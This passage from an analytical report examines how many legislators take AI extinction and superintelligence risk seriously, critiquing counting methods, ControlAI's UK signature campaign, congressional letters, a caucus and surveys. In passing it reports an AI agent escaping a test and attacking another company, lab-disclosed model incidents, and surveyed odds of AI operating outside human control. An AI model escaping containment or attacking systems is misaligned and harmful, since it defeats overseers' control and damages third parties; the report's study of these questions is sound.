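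Other statements don't fit a single label. At the June 2025 House hearing where Mark Beall testified, Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* and described a "rogue AI army" that had escaped human control. In the same speech he said that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI and would use it to "surveil and suppress us" (U.S. Congress, 2025). He also said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until it was known to be safe, as quoted in Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. He holds both worries, and a score for each can record that, but a coder who read only the middle of his speech would put him with the China group.

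The method also misses people. Dusty Johnson, a Republican, isn't on the list, though he asked about the danger at the same hearing as Tokuda, who is. *Congress Asks Better Questions* quotes the AI analyst Peter Wildeford calling that hearing the most AGI-serious congressional discussion in history. Three of the 14 members on the safety list (Krishnamoorthi, Tokuda and Nathaniel Moran) took part in it. Members of other committees might have said similar things if asked.

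A member's public statements are also not always in the member's own words. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that an aide to Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, had pasted a chatbot's answer into the summary of an amendment, including the words "Claude responded:". Claude may therefore have collected some quotes that it had written itself. In *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Decker studied members' adoption of AI by running everything Congress has produced through software that detects AI-written text, though such software also makes mistakes.

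The list is also out of date. By September, Sanders had moved from warning about AI to calling for a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The 21 also do not include Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, who were working on an AI safety bill that month, as Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*.

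### Correcting a small count for errors

Any scoring method will leave out some people who hold a position and include some who don't. *Sensitivity* is the share of those who hold it that the method correctly includes. *Specificity* is the share of everyone else that it correctly leaves out. The share a researcher observes combines correct and mistaken inclusions:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

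Rearranging this gives a correction that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Nobody has measured the specificity or sensitivity of the scores of Congress, so suppose they are 98% and 80%. The observed share is 21 out of 535, or 0.039. The true share is then (0.039 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1), or about 2.5%, which is 13 members. The method would have found about 11 of those 13, and the other ten names on the list would be mistakes.

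When few members hold a position, a method that correctly classifies 98% of those who don't hold it can still produce a list that is about half wrong. About 522 members would not hold the position, and the method would wrongly list 2% of them, or about ten people, nearly as many as it correctly lists. The table keeps sensitivity at 80% and varies only specificity.

| Specificity | Corrected share | Members | Mistakes among the 21 |
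|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.9% | 26 | 0 |
| 99% | 3.7% | 20 | 5 |
| 98% | 2.5% | 13 | 10 |
| 97% | 1.2% | 6 | 16 |
| 96% | Below zero | None | All 21 |

At 96% specificity, we would expect false positives alone to produce 21 names even if nobody in Congress took AGI seriously. Sensitivity matters much less. With specificity at 98%, raising sensitivity from 60% to 100% lowers the corrected share from 3.3% to 2.0%. Estimates are also much more reliable for common positions. If half of Congress appeared to hold a view, reducing specificity from 100% to 98% would lower the corrected share from 62.5% to 61.5%.

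The assumed specificity of 98% is not especially low. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) used a Google model to find parliamentary speeches about AI and work, and compared its selections with a human coder's on 538 speeches. The model found 95.7% of the speeches the coder considered relevant, and the coder agreed with 96.9% of the model's selections. These figures and the overall agreement of 97.8% imply a specificity of about 98.7%. Correcting the count of 21 members of Congress using the 95.7% and 98.7% rates would reduce it to about 15.

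Only 3% of the speeches the model marked as relevant in that test were mistakes, because about 30% of all the speeches were relevant. If the same model had to find a position held by 3% of people, about a third of those it picked would be mistakes. It also did worse on 190 speeches chosen to be difficult, where a second human coder agreed with it about relevance only 85.8% of the time. Whether a politician takes AGI seriously is probably harder to judge than whether a speech is about jobs.

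There are two reasons to think that 13 is too low. First, members without quotes could not be included by mistake, so the correction should arguably cover only the 384 who had them. At the original rates, this gives about 17 members, or 3.2% of Congress. Second, the author's checks should have removed invented quotations from the published list, though not doubtful interpretations of real quotations such as Burlison's. Several people could improve the estimate in a few days by reading the evidence on all 21 members, and on a random sample of the rest, without seeing the scores.

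### Party and concern

The author found no obvious difference between the parties in how seriously members took AGI, which fits the even split of ten Democrats and ten Republicans. The plot for existential risk looked "mostly like noise", but a majority of the most worried members were Democrats. The 14 members with some concern for safety were nine Democrats, four Republicans and Sanders. This is weak evidence of a party difference, since 13 coin tosses split 9 to 4 or wider about a quarter of the time.

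Democrats and Republicans on the list differ more in what they fear. Nine of the ten Democrats show some concern for safety, and six of the ten Republicans are mainly worried about China. If party made no difference, a split this uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time. But Westerman's quotation might justify moving him to the safety group, which would raise that figure to 14%.

The author also thought moderates might be less worried than members on either extreme, which would make the plot look like a U. A reader of *What Washington Says About AGI* replied that polarisation alone could produce this shape. If Congress had 100 moderates and 435 members nearer the extremes, and 4% of each group were worried, the plot would show four worried moderates and 17 worried members on the two sides. The unworried members' dots, at the bottom of the plot, are so crowded that readers can't see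 that there are fewer in the middle there too. The author called this reasonable and still suspected the U was real, but admitted there was no strong evidence for it. Another reader, who had recently started working in policy, warned that politicians' words may not match their beliefs or their votes.

Mathur found a much clearer division when she classified members by their attitude to AI in general. Nearly 70% of Republicans were positive and nearly 60% of Democrats were critical, while fewer than 15% of either party took the opposite view. Her "critical" category included members who wanted to protect state AI laws or worried about privacy, so it is a poor measure of concern about extinction. A member can be critical of AI without thinking it will ever be very powerful. Westerman seems to think AI is dangerous and that America must win the race anyway.

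She also emailed every member asking whether they agreed with their category. Anxious press officers for Democrats called to say that "critical" was too simple, and she moved about a dozen of them to "mixed", so the share of Democrats rated critical must originally have been nearer 70%. The corrected figure may not be more accurate, because press officers have their own reasons for wanting a vaguer label. Dave Min, a Democrat from California, had warned earlier in the year that AI might lead to "a revolution on our hands". After her email, his office sent a statement that also praised the "tremendous innovation" AI was bringing.

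Some of the division may come from which party holds power. Chueri and Törnberg found that parties in government were more likely than opposition parties to present AI as an opportunity, after controlling for ideology, country and year. In 2024, twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats in the House agreed on 85 recommendations about AI. Seth Magaziner, a Democrat, told Mathur that Trump's hands-off approach had since set Congress back.

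### Why counting the word "AI" doesn't work

The best-known figures on legislatures' interest in AI are word counts. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* counted 1,889 mentions of "artificial intelligence" in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries and territories in 2024, up from 1,557 in 2023 and more than nine times the number in 2016. Spain had the most with 314, followed by Ireland with 145. These are the latest figures in the series, because the *AI Index Report 2026* counts laws and hearing witnesses instead.

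A "mention" in the 2025 count is a session in which the phrase occurs at least once. An hour-long debate about banning superintelligence therefore adds one mention, the same as a passing remark about AI in hospital scheduling. Under this rule, the four days on which the Lords discussed superintelligence or loss of control in early 2026 would have added at most four mentions.

Counting witnesses has similar problems. The number of witnesses at AI-related hearings in Congress rose from 5 in 2017 to 131 in 2023, and was 102 in 2025. Stanford HAI sorts them into subjects such as energy, privacy and national security, but has no category for loss of control, so a witness who warned about extinction could easily end up in the same category as one who sells software to the Pentagon.

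Chueri and Törnberg show how many irrelevant speeches a word search can pick up. They collected about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026, and searched them for terms related to AI and automation. The share of speeches containing at least one of these terms rose from 1.06% in 2023 to 1.70% in early 2026. But of the 19,411 speeches they found, only 5,317 had anything to do with work, even under a broad definition that included productivity. A word search is therefore a poor guide to how often politicians talk about AI and jobs, and it must be a worse one for superintelligence, which they discuss far less.

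Even their more careful coding would not help much here, because they designed it for a different question. It puts moratoria in the same category as robot taxes and limits on workplace surveillance. They also covered only debates in the main chamber of each lower house, which leaves out the House of Lords and the hearing where Krishnamoorthi played *The Matrix*.

More specific search terms can also misclassify statements. At a House roundtable described on Rep. Min's website, members' worries ranged from chatbots and fake pornography to war and energy use. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, told them, "I don't think it's going to kill us". A search for "kill us" would count this as a warning. He then said that the government should seriously fund AI safety research, so a human coder would also have to think about how to classify him.

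## Signed statements, open letters and caucuses

A signed statement avoids most of these coding problems, because every signatory has agreed to the same words. But campaigners usually write the words, and they want as many politicians as possible to sign. In the UK, ControlAI, which helped several peers with their speeches in January 2026, had collected 125 politicians' signatures by 5 May that year.

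### What the signatories agreed to

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* has three short paragraphs. In the first, signatories note that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. This is true, since they did so in the Center for AI Safety's 2023 open letter. A politician could therefore honestly agree with this paragraph while thinking they were all mistaken.

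The second paragraph praises specialised AI for its benefits to growth, science and medicine, then states that "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security." This is the strongest claim that signatories make in their own voice. It doesn't commit them to a view on how likely superintelligence is, when it might arrive or how it would compromise security. Both someone who expects it to kill everyone and someone who mainly fears that China will build it first could agree.

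The third paragraph calls for regulation, not a ban. It states that the UK can get the benefits of AI and reduce the risks by "delivering on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", which Labour made in its manifesto. Opposition politicians routinely criticise governments for breaking promises, so they risk little by endorsing this paragraph. Endorsing it is slightly more awkward for Labour MPs, though they can point out that they stood on that manifesto.

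The signatories want quite different things. Viscount Camrose, a former AI minister, called for global rules with "tripwires" that would require testing and off switches for very powerful models (City AM, *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*). Lord Goldsmith had asked for a ban. Another signatory wanted the AI Security Institute to become the regulator (LabourList, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, 2025). Baroness Berger wants the government to formally recognise superintelligence as a security threat, but she also defines success as "serious and significant investment" in British AI (Ahmed, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat*, 2026).

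People also describe the same signatures differently. ControlAI presents the signatories as supporters of its campaign "on preventing extinction risk from AI". In Andrea (2026), a forum post, the group's founder Andrea Miotti says they recognise superintelligence as a national security threat, which is closer to what they signed. California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI* had to correct a claim that the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed ControlAI's campaign, when they had signed the 2023 letter.

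### Who signed

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a post by lgonza and a co-author, gives the fullest account of the campaign. Of the 125 signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The Westminster signatories made up about 6.5% of the 1,425 members of the two Houses. The post gives a higher figure, about 8.9% of all parliamentarians, apparently by dividing all 125 signatories by the membership of Westminster alone. Adding the 279 seats the three devolved legislatures then had to the denominator lowers the share to 7.3%.

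A May 2026 version of ControlAI's public list names 120 people (121 entries, but one MP appears twice): 44 MPs, 44 peers and all 32 signatories from devolved legislatures. So the five missing signatories must be MPs or peers. They may not have wanted to be named publicly, or the website may have been out of date.

Twenty-five of the 44 MPs stood for Labour in 2024, which is about 6% of the party's 402 MPs. That share matters most to a campaign that needs the governing party's votes. Three of the 44 are Conservatives (3% of 116) and one is a Liberal Democrat (1% of 72). The smaller parties are far better represented. The list includes all four Plaid Cymru MPs, all four Greens elected in 2024 and five of the nine SNP members elected that year.

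A politician's absence from the list is weak evidence of opposition. Only one Liberal Democrat MP was on it, yet the party's leader, Ed Davey, went on to ask the prime minister for a global pause. Lord Strasburger, who explained the danger more fully than anyone else in the Lords debate of 29 January, is missing too. But signing is some evidence of support. Four of the ten peers who spoke in that debate are on the May list, and all four supported a moratorium, while Strasburger was the only one of the other six who did.

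The list's growth slowed. ControlAI had just over 100 signatories in December 2025, about a year after it started. Five months later it had 125, a rate of about 60 a year. At the end of July, Ahmed still put the number at "more than 125". This may be because the most sympathetic politicians signed first, or because the staff turned to other work, such as the campaign for a ban.

### Half of whom?

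According to lgonza, the signatures came from more than 160 meetings, and about 48.5% of the politicians who met ControlAI signed. Andrea rounds this to one in two of the UK lawmakers the group briefs. That rate might not hold if ControlAI briefed all of Parliament.

The denominator includes only politicians who agreed to a meeting and did not already support the campaign. It excludes those who signed by email or in person before the briefing began, which is sensible because their signatures don't show whether a briefing persuades anyone. But it also excludes everyone who declined the invitation or never answered it. ControlAI started by contacting every lawmaker, so this group must be the great majority.

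As a rough illustration, suppose that ControlAI approached all 1,704 members of the four legislatures and that each of 160 meetings was with a different unconvinced politician. About 78 people (48.5% of 160) would then have signed after a meeting, and the other 47 signatories would have signed without a meeting or before theirs started. About 1,500 people, or 88% of those approached, would have neither taken a meeting nor signed. The campaign's success rate would be 48.5% among those who took a meeting and 7.3% among everyone it approached.

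The real numbers will differ somewhat, since some politicians may have had two meetings and one briefing was for the prime minister's office. But unless they differ a lot, over a third of the signatories signed without being persuaded by a briefing. Constituents' emails explain only five to ten of these signatures, by lgonza's estimate. The rest of these signatories may have just read a short message and thought it sounded reasonable.

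The rate might help predict what would happen if ControlAI met a few more politicians of the same kind. Even that prediction could be wrong, because people who agree to a meeting about superintelligence in the first year are probably more curious about it than those who agree in the third. We also can't tell from the rate why half of those briefed did not sign. Some will have rejected the argument. But ministers cannot easily sign a demand on their own government, and others may have wanted to ask their party first.

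### Comparing ControlAI with eight other campaigns

In a post, lgonza tried to judge whether 125 signatures in 16 months is a lot by comparing ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. Both of the post's writers belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. They let ControlAI comment on a draft, and they conclude that giving it more money is probably among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from superintelligence. They disclose all this at the start and invite criticism.

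| Campaign | Names collected | Time taken | What a name on the list means | How demanding, according to lgonza |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | Support for the statement | High |
| Zero Hour | 246 parliamentarians | About 5.5 years | Support for a particular climate bill | High |
| People's Pledge | 87 MPs | About 12 months | Support for a referendum on the EU | Moderate |
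| Conservative Environment Network | Over 130 at its peak | 15 years | Membership, on broad principles | Low |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | About 50 politicians | About 3 years | Open letters against net zero policies | Medium |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign | 1,152 local councillors | About 2 months | An online pledge | High |
| Greenpeace Climate Vote | 223,737 voters | About 12 months | A pledge to be a "climate voter" | Very low |
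| Results UK | Over 375 parliamentarians | 40 years | Membership of cross-party groups | Low |
| The Big Ask (Friends of the Earth) | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | A signature on a motion MPs rarely debate | Moderate to high |

ControlAI gained about 94 names a year, faster than most of the other campaigns. It had about three staff working on Parliament, no contacts there when it began, and a subject that few politicians had heard of. The comparison is also demanding in one respect, because lgonza chose well-known and fairly successful campaigns. A random sample of British campaigns would include many forgotten ones.

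But the ranking changes if only MPs are counted. The 87 names on the People's Pledge were all MPs, while ControlAI had 46 or 47 MPs after 16 months, or about 35 a year, so the People's Pledge recruited MPs two and a half times as fast. The claim about efficiency is also uncertain. lgonza calculates that ControlAI recruited about 31 parliamentarians a year for each full-time parliamentary worker, and ranks it above Zero Hour. But Zero Hour recruited about 45 a year with one or two such workers, or 22 to 45 per worker, so it may have been more or less efficient than ControlAI.

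A bigger difficulty is that any campaign can collect more names by asking for less. The post accounts for this by rating how demanding each request was, but the ratings are its writers' own judgement. It rates ControlAI's request as high, the same as Zero Hour's, although Zero Hour's supporters back a specific bill and ControlAI's ask the government to keep a promise. It rates the People's Pledge only as moderate, although 81 Conservative MPs defied their whips to vote for a referendum in October 2011. Swapping the ratings for ControlAI and the People's Pledge would make ControlAI's speed less impressive.

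The novelty of the subject could also make signatures either harder or easier to get. lgonza treats it as a handicap, and finds only one sitting legislator anywhere, the US congressman Ted Lieu, who had signed a statement on extinction risk before ControlAI began. But a new issue has no party line for a signatory to break and few angry constituents, whereas an MP who signed a pledge about the EU in 2011 was sure to annoy someone.

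The post also acknowledges that collecting names quickly is different from changing the law. The Big Ask led to the Climate Change Act 2008, and the People's Pledge contributed to the referendum on leaving the EU. Both campaigns built a large public following as well as a list of politicians.

### From regulation to a ban

On 11 September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Andy Burnham asking him to support Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence, and to use the UK's presidency of the G20 to pursue an international agreement. These requests went much further than the statement does. The signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*). Labour's manifesto did not promise to ban superintelligence, so its MPs could not claim to be holding the government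 to a manifesto commitment.

The letter's 70 signatories make up about 4.9% of the two Houses, compared with 6.5% for the statement. The two lists may contain different people, so these figures don't show that three quarters of those who want regulation also want a ban. Together the lists cover between 93 people, if everyone who signed the letter also signed the statement, and 163 (11% of Westminster), if nobody did. Of the five signatories Stan names, four (Butler, Goldsmith, John McDonnell and Arlene Foster) are on the May list, and the broadcaster Floella Benjamin is not. That suggests a large overlap, although the names journalists pick are not a random sample. Comparing the full lists by hand would show how many people signed both.

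The two lists also come from different times, the count from May and the letter from September. In July, OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had escaped from a test and attacked another company, Hugging Face. Some people who signed the letter might not have done so in May.

An article under a politician's own name usually requires more of them than a signature, because they have to give reasons. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, published by the defence think tank RUSI, the former defence secretary Lord Browne compares superintelligence with nuclear weapons. Before the first nuclear test, he writes, some scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they went ahead only after calculating that this was extremely unlikely. AI scientists have made no such reassuring calculation. He adds that a nuclear weapon cannot copy itself, improve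 itself or resist being switched off. He wants the UK to ban superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of countries to ban it everywhere.

Browne plainly understands the argument he endorses, though he may not have written every sentence of his article himself. He warns that such systems would compromise national security "and upend international stability". The same four words appear in the definition of superintelligence in an amendment that ControlAI helped Sobel to draft, which Andrea quotes. Browne worked on nuclear disarmament for years, so he probably chose the comparison with nuclear weapons himself. He was retiring from the Lords when he wrote the article, so he had little to lose by it, and a new count of sitting peers should leave him out.

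Even people who call for a prohibition can mean different things by it. Browne says he signed the public call of October 2025 for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. A politician could sign that call and still oppose a permanent ban. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who also signed, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures, as quoted in The Independent's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*.

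### Canada and Germany

ControlAI has tried the same approach in Canada and Germany, with one employee in each country. Andrea reports that the number of lawmakers briefed there rose from about 50 to over 100 in the first few months of 2026. By May, the employee in Canada alone had met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, according to lgonza. If they were all federal politicians, that would be 22% of Canada's 343 MPs and 105 senators, a far larger share than the group had met in the UK.

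These are counts of briefings, and neither post gives a number of signatories for either country. A politician who attends a briefing has paid attention to the warning but may have thought it absurd. There is no good reason to apply the British conversion rate to Canada, which would give about 49 supporters, because ControlAI's new Canadian campaign asks for a prohibition, unlike its British statement. Andrea credits the work in Canada with prompting a series of parliamentary hearings on superintelligence. The witnesses included two people from ControlAI and several others who share its concerns.

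ControlAI also says it has briefed more than 300 lawmakers in the UK, the US, Canada and Germany. This total reflects how active its staff have been, but it can't readily be expressed as a percentage because there is no obvious group to divide it by.

### Two letters and a caucus in Congress

On 13 May 2026, 35 members of the US House of Representatives wrote to Sean Cairncross, the White House official in charge of cybersecurity policy. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had counted 32 signatories, but the final text from the Office of Rep. Bob Latta (2026), the Ohio Republican who led the effort, lists 19 Republicans and 16 Democrats. Together they make up 8% of the House, a larger percentage than signed ControlAI's statement at Westminster.

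It was mostly about software security. Anthropic had announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and that more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched. The members wanted a plan for handling large numbers of such discoveries, and access to the models for people who defend computer systems. They also worried that China would steal the models.

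These members had clearly received one of the three messages, the one about power. They expected general-purpose models to gain dangerous new abilities in biology, chemistry and nuclear research before federal agencies had time to adjust. They described the danger of people misusing AI, but did not mention losing control or extinction. They did not ask for any limit on development, and they ended by hoping to preserve American leadership. They came closest to discussing superintelligence when they asked officials to monitor how well AI can do AI research, including building its own successors, because this ability might leave the government less time to respond.

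Four of the signatories (Bill Foster, Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Raja Krishnamoorthi) have warned elsewhere that AI could escape control or threaten humanity. The letter is not evidence that the other 31 agree.

A second letter, from September, came closer to the warning but had only ten signatories. They wrote to the leaders of both parties in the House after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents involving their models. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*, they asked for immediate legislation on oversight, security and transparency, and called the incidents "warning shots before true catastrophes occur". The House was about to leave for the election campaign, so some members who agreed may not have had time to sign.

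On 19 November, after the elections, three members launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, an informal group of legislators with a shared interest. *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026) lists "loss of control over advanced systems" among the risks. The caucus plans to endorse bills and to have experts brief members when something goes wrong. It started with 29 members, including the three co-chairs, or 6.7% of the House. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) gives the number as 26, which excludes the co-chairs.

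Joining a caucus takes little effort, and this one is open to people who disagree about what to do. Whitesides rejected both "doing nothing" and "banning AI altogether", yet the founding members include Greg Casar, who sponsored the bill to ban superintelligence. Casar could reply that superintelligence is only one kind of AI. A one-page summary that Smalley quotes focuses on hackers who use AI, so some members may have joined for the same reason that others signed the letter in May. The co-chairs have made a larger commitment than the other members because they have to find staff to run the group.

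Unlike the British lists, these three are easy to compare name by name. They contain 74 names but only 56 different people, about 13% of the House, so adding up the lists would overstate the number of members involved by about a third. Twelve members of the caucus had also signed the letter in May. Five people are on all three lists: Beyer, Lieu, Sara Jacobs, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, the only Republican among them.

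### What elections do to a list

The Conservative Environment Network, which encourages Conservatives to support environmental policies, spent years recruiting MPs and had over 130 at its peak, or about 37% of the parliamentary party. After the 2024 election it had 49, according to lgonza, who takes this as a sign that organising within a single party is fragile. (The post's table gives 80 current supporters, perhaps because it includes peers.)

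The network lost more than 60% of its MPs, but so did the party as a whole, which won only 121 seats. The network's 49 MPs were 40% of that total, so its share of Conservative MPs hardly changed. A count of names would show a collapse, but a percentage would show almost no change, even though the party was no longer in government and the network's influence on the government must have fallen a great deal.

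ControlAI's list is less exposed to one party's defeat, but signatories still leave their legislatures. Scotland and Wales held elections on 7 May 2026, two days after the count of 125, so all 25 Scottish and Welsh signatories had to win re-election or leave. At least eight of the 44 peers on the May list, including Lord Fairfax and Viscount Camrose, had inherited their right to sit in the Lords and would have lost their seats in April unless the government gave them life peerages. lgonza's chart of the campaign's growth is cumulative, so it doesn't fall when signatories leave.

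Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the next US House and Republicans at least 173, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). More than half the signatories of the May letter were Republicans, whereas 21 of the 29 caucus members are Democrats and all of them joined after the election. A larger share of the letter's signatories than of the caucus members will therefore probably leave office in January.

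## Surveys, interviews and private conversations

Speeches, quotations and signatures only record what politicians chose to make public. A minister might be very worried about superintelligence but still defend the government's policy in public. An MP might read out a campaigner's speech about extinction and soon forget it. The 151 members of Congress without substantial quotes about AI in *What Washington Says About AGI* could be worried or uninterested, or may never have had a reason to mention it.

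Politicians sometimes voice worries in less formal settings that they leave out of speeches. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026) reports that at the House roundtable in April 2026, John McGuire, a Republican from Virginia, was concerned that an AI system might stop American forces from taking lethal action because it judged the action immoral. He was worried about AI disobeying people rather than killing them. The meeting was hardly private, since a news story about it appeared the same day.

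### What surveys have asked

An anonymous survey lets politicians be more honest, but it is hard to find one that asked the right people the right question. In May 2023, YouGov surveyed MPs for Appraise, a network of people who work in AI policy, which published the results as *MP survey 2023* (2023). HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS* covers a survey of congressional aides by CNCT Capitol Pulse. *AI use surges among policymakers* (Hawkins, 2026) reports a Penta Group survey of federal policymakers and senior staff. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of national security practitioners by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank.

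| Who answered | When | Replies | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK MPs | May 2023 | Over 100 | Their feelings about AI, and whether they understand what it means for society | 44% optimistic; 23% feel they understand |
| US congressional aides | Published by February 2026 | Number not given | Who should regulate AI | 57% want federal and state rules; 37% want only federal ones |
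| US federal policymakers and senior staff | Published April 2026 | 2,060 | Whether AI informs their view of a topic | 27%, up from 17% in 2025 |
| US national security practitioners | April to July 2026 | 111 of 350 invited | The chance that AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median answer 33% |

Only the last of these results is about losing control, and few of its respondents had worked in a legislature. None of the four surveys was designed to cover US state legislators or the European Parliament. They therefore don't show how many sitting legislators have heard the warning, believe it or would vote for a ban.

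The survey of MPs is also old, from before the 2024 election, when Rishi Sunak was prime minister. Carter's *Only 6% of MPs Confident in Existing UK Regulators to Govern AI* reports what may be its most relevant result, that just 6% of MPs thought existing regulators had the skills to regulate AI, with almost no difference between Labour and the Conservatives. That suggests MPs might have been receptive to the restriction message, but an MP could doubt the regulators because of worries about privacy or jobs rather than superintelligence.

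The survey of congressional aides shows how support for regulation can be unrelated to concern about extinction. Trump wanted to exclude most state regulation of AI, so the aides were mainly choosing between levels of government. An aide who thinks superintelligence is nonsense could still prefer a mix of federal and state rules. There are about 12,000 congressional aides, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026), so even 600 replies would be 5% of them. HillFaith also reports that 77% of Republican women supported the mix, a figure that could be based on very few people.

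Penta's survey had by far the most replies, but it was about using AI. Policymakers who use a chatbot for background research may never have considered whether future AI systems could escape control.

### What the national security survey found

Most of the practitioners expected AI systems resembling AGI by 2032, and systems resembling superintelligence about five years later. 87% of them gave at least a 10% probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. Their estimates varied widely, with the middle half ranging from 15% to 75%.

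*AI and the Future of National Security*, the Institute for Security and Technology's web page summarising the results, states that 33% of respondents "expected that scenario to occur within 10 years". In the full report, 33% is the median probability respondents gave, not the share who expected the scenario. The published figures don't give the share who thought loss of control more likely than not, but it must be between 25% and 50%, because at least a quarter of respondents answered 75% or higher and at least half answered 33% or lower.

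The practitioners were much less likely to expect mass death. The summary page describes the loss of control as irreversible, and a catastrophe as the deaths of at least ten million people. Only 40% of respondents put the chance of a catastrophe at 5% or more. If the same people answered both questions, at least 47% of them put the chance of loss of control at 10% or more and the chance of catastrophe below 5%. They may have imagined a system that nobody could switch off but that did limited damage. Campaigners who quoted only the 33% would omit this difference.

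Respondents also worried more about people than about AI acting on its own. When they ranked the top three threats to national security, 72% included misuse by adversaries and 39% included people gradually ceding their agency to AI.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge the survey's limitations. The institute recruited people from its professional networks and others they suggested, and more than 93% of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the October 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence, supported the survey. Respondents could receive $150 for taking part. About 16 of the roughly 97 respondents who had served in government (17%) had been members of Congress, congressional staff or employees of a congressional support agency.

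The survey is decent evidence that many American security specialists who work on AI take loss of control seriously. It closed on 15 July, before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack on Hugging Face, so the responses weren't a reaction to the attack.

### What the people who didn't answer might think

Suppose a researcher emails all 650 MPs to ask whether they are worried about losing control of AI. A hundred answer, and 60 of those are worried. These MPs decided for themselves whether to answer, so the researcher can't conclude that 60% of all MPs are worried, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points. That margin assumes that the researcher picked the 100 MPs at random.

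The true share depends on the 550 who stayed silent:

true share = response rate × share worried among those who answered + (1 − response rate) × share worried among the silent

The response rate here is 100/650, or about 15%.

| Share worried among the 550 silent MPs | Share worried among all 650 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 30% | 35% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 100% | 94% |

Without assumptions about the MPs who didn't respond, we can say only that between 9% and 94% of MPs are worried. The two extremes are very unlikely, but the direction of the survey's bias is unclear. MPs who are interested in AI are more likely to open an email about it, which would make the survey's 60% too high. Ministers may be worried but never answer surveys, which would make it too low. For a majority of the Commons to be worried, about 48% of the MPs who didn't respond would have to be.

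The gap between the two bounds equals the share of people who didn't answer, so a high response rate can matter more than the number of replies. If a researcher picked 100 MPs at random and kept contacting them until 80 answered, and 48 of the 80 were worried, then between 48% and 68% of the 100 would be worried. The 100 might not represent the Commons perfectly, but these 80 replies would still be far more informative than the 100 from volunteers.

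The same calculation applies to the national security survey. About 97 of the 111 respondents put the chance of losing control at 10% or more. Among all 350 people invited, the share who would do so could be anywhere from 28% to 96%. No formula can extend the result from the institute's contacts to everyone who works in national security.

### What ControlAI's staff heard in private

Leticia García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's work with UK parliamentarians, has probably discussed superintelligence in private with more of them than almost anyone. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she describes 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026. Fourteen were for staff alone, which leaves 126 parliamentarians. MPs made up 42% of the sample, or between 50 and 60 people, which is less than a tenth of the Commons.

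She doesn't report how many had already heard that AI might cause human extinction. The nearest figure is in an earlier post, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, in which García Martínez estimates that 80–85% of parliamentarians were "only somewhat familiar with AI", mostly from using chatbots for basic tasks. That doesn't measure awareness of extinction risk, since a peer who has never used a chatbot might have read about the risk in a newspaper. Andrea says ControlAI "often" meets lawmakers who had never heard of the risks of superintelligence, but "often" could mean a fifth of them or four fifths.

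The objections they raised were often quite basic. Some thought technology bosses were exaggerating the danger to attract investment. García Martínez replied that scientists with no such interest were also worried, and that some employees had been willing to give up millions of dollars to speak out. One parliamentarian was confident that if a company's AI posed unacceptable risks, "the board will stop it". García Martínez suggests responding by asking whether boards always prevent harm. This shows that a board could fail, but not that it is likely to.

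A member of staff told her ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" Others thought AI would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against people, or that governments had no chance of controlling something so powerful if they couldn't remove suicide videos from the internet. One parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" This person may have accepted the whole argument and still seen no reason to spend more time on it.

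The four peers who opposed a moratorium in the Lords on 29 January mainly argued that it would be unenforceable or that dangerous groups would ignore it. Neither argument is among the challenges in her first post. That may be because ControlAI's statement asked for regulation in the UK, so parliamentarians had less reason to think about whether China would cheat. ControlAI's early briefings therefore probably didn't test the arguments that matter most for a ban.

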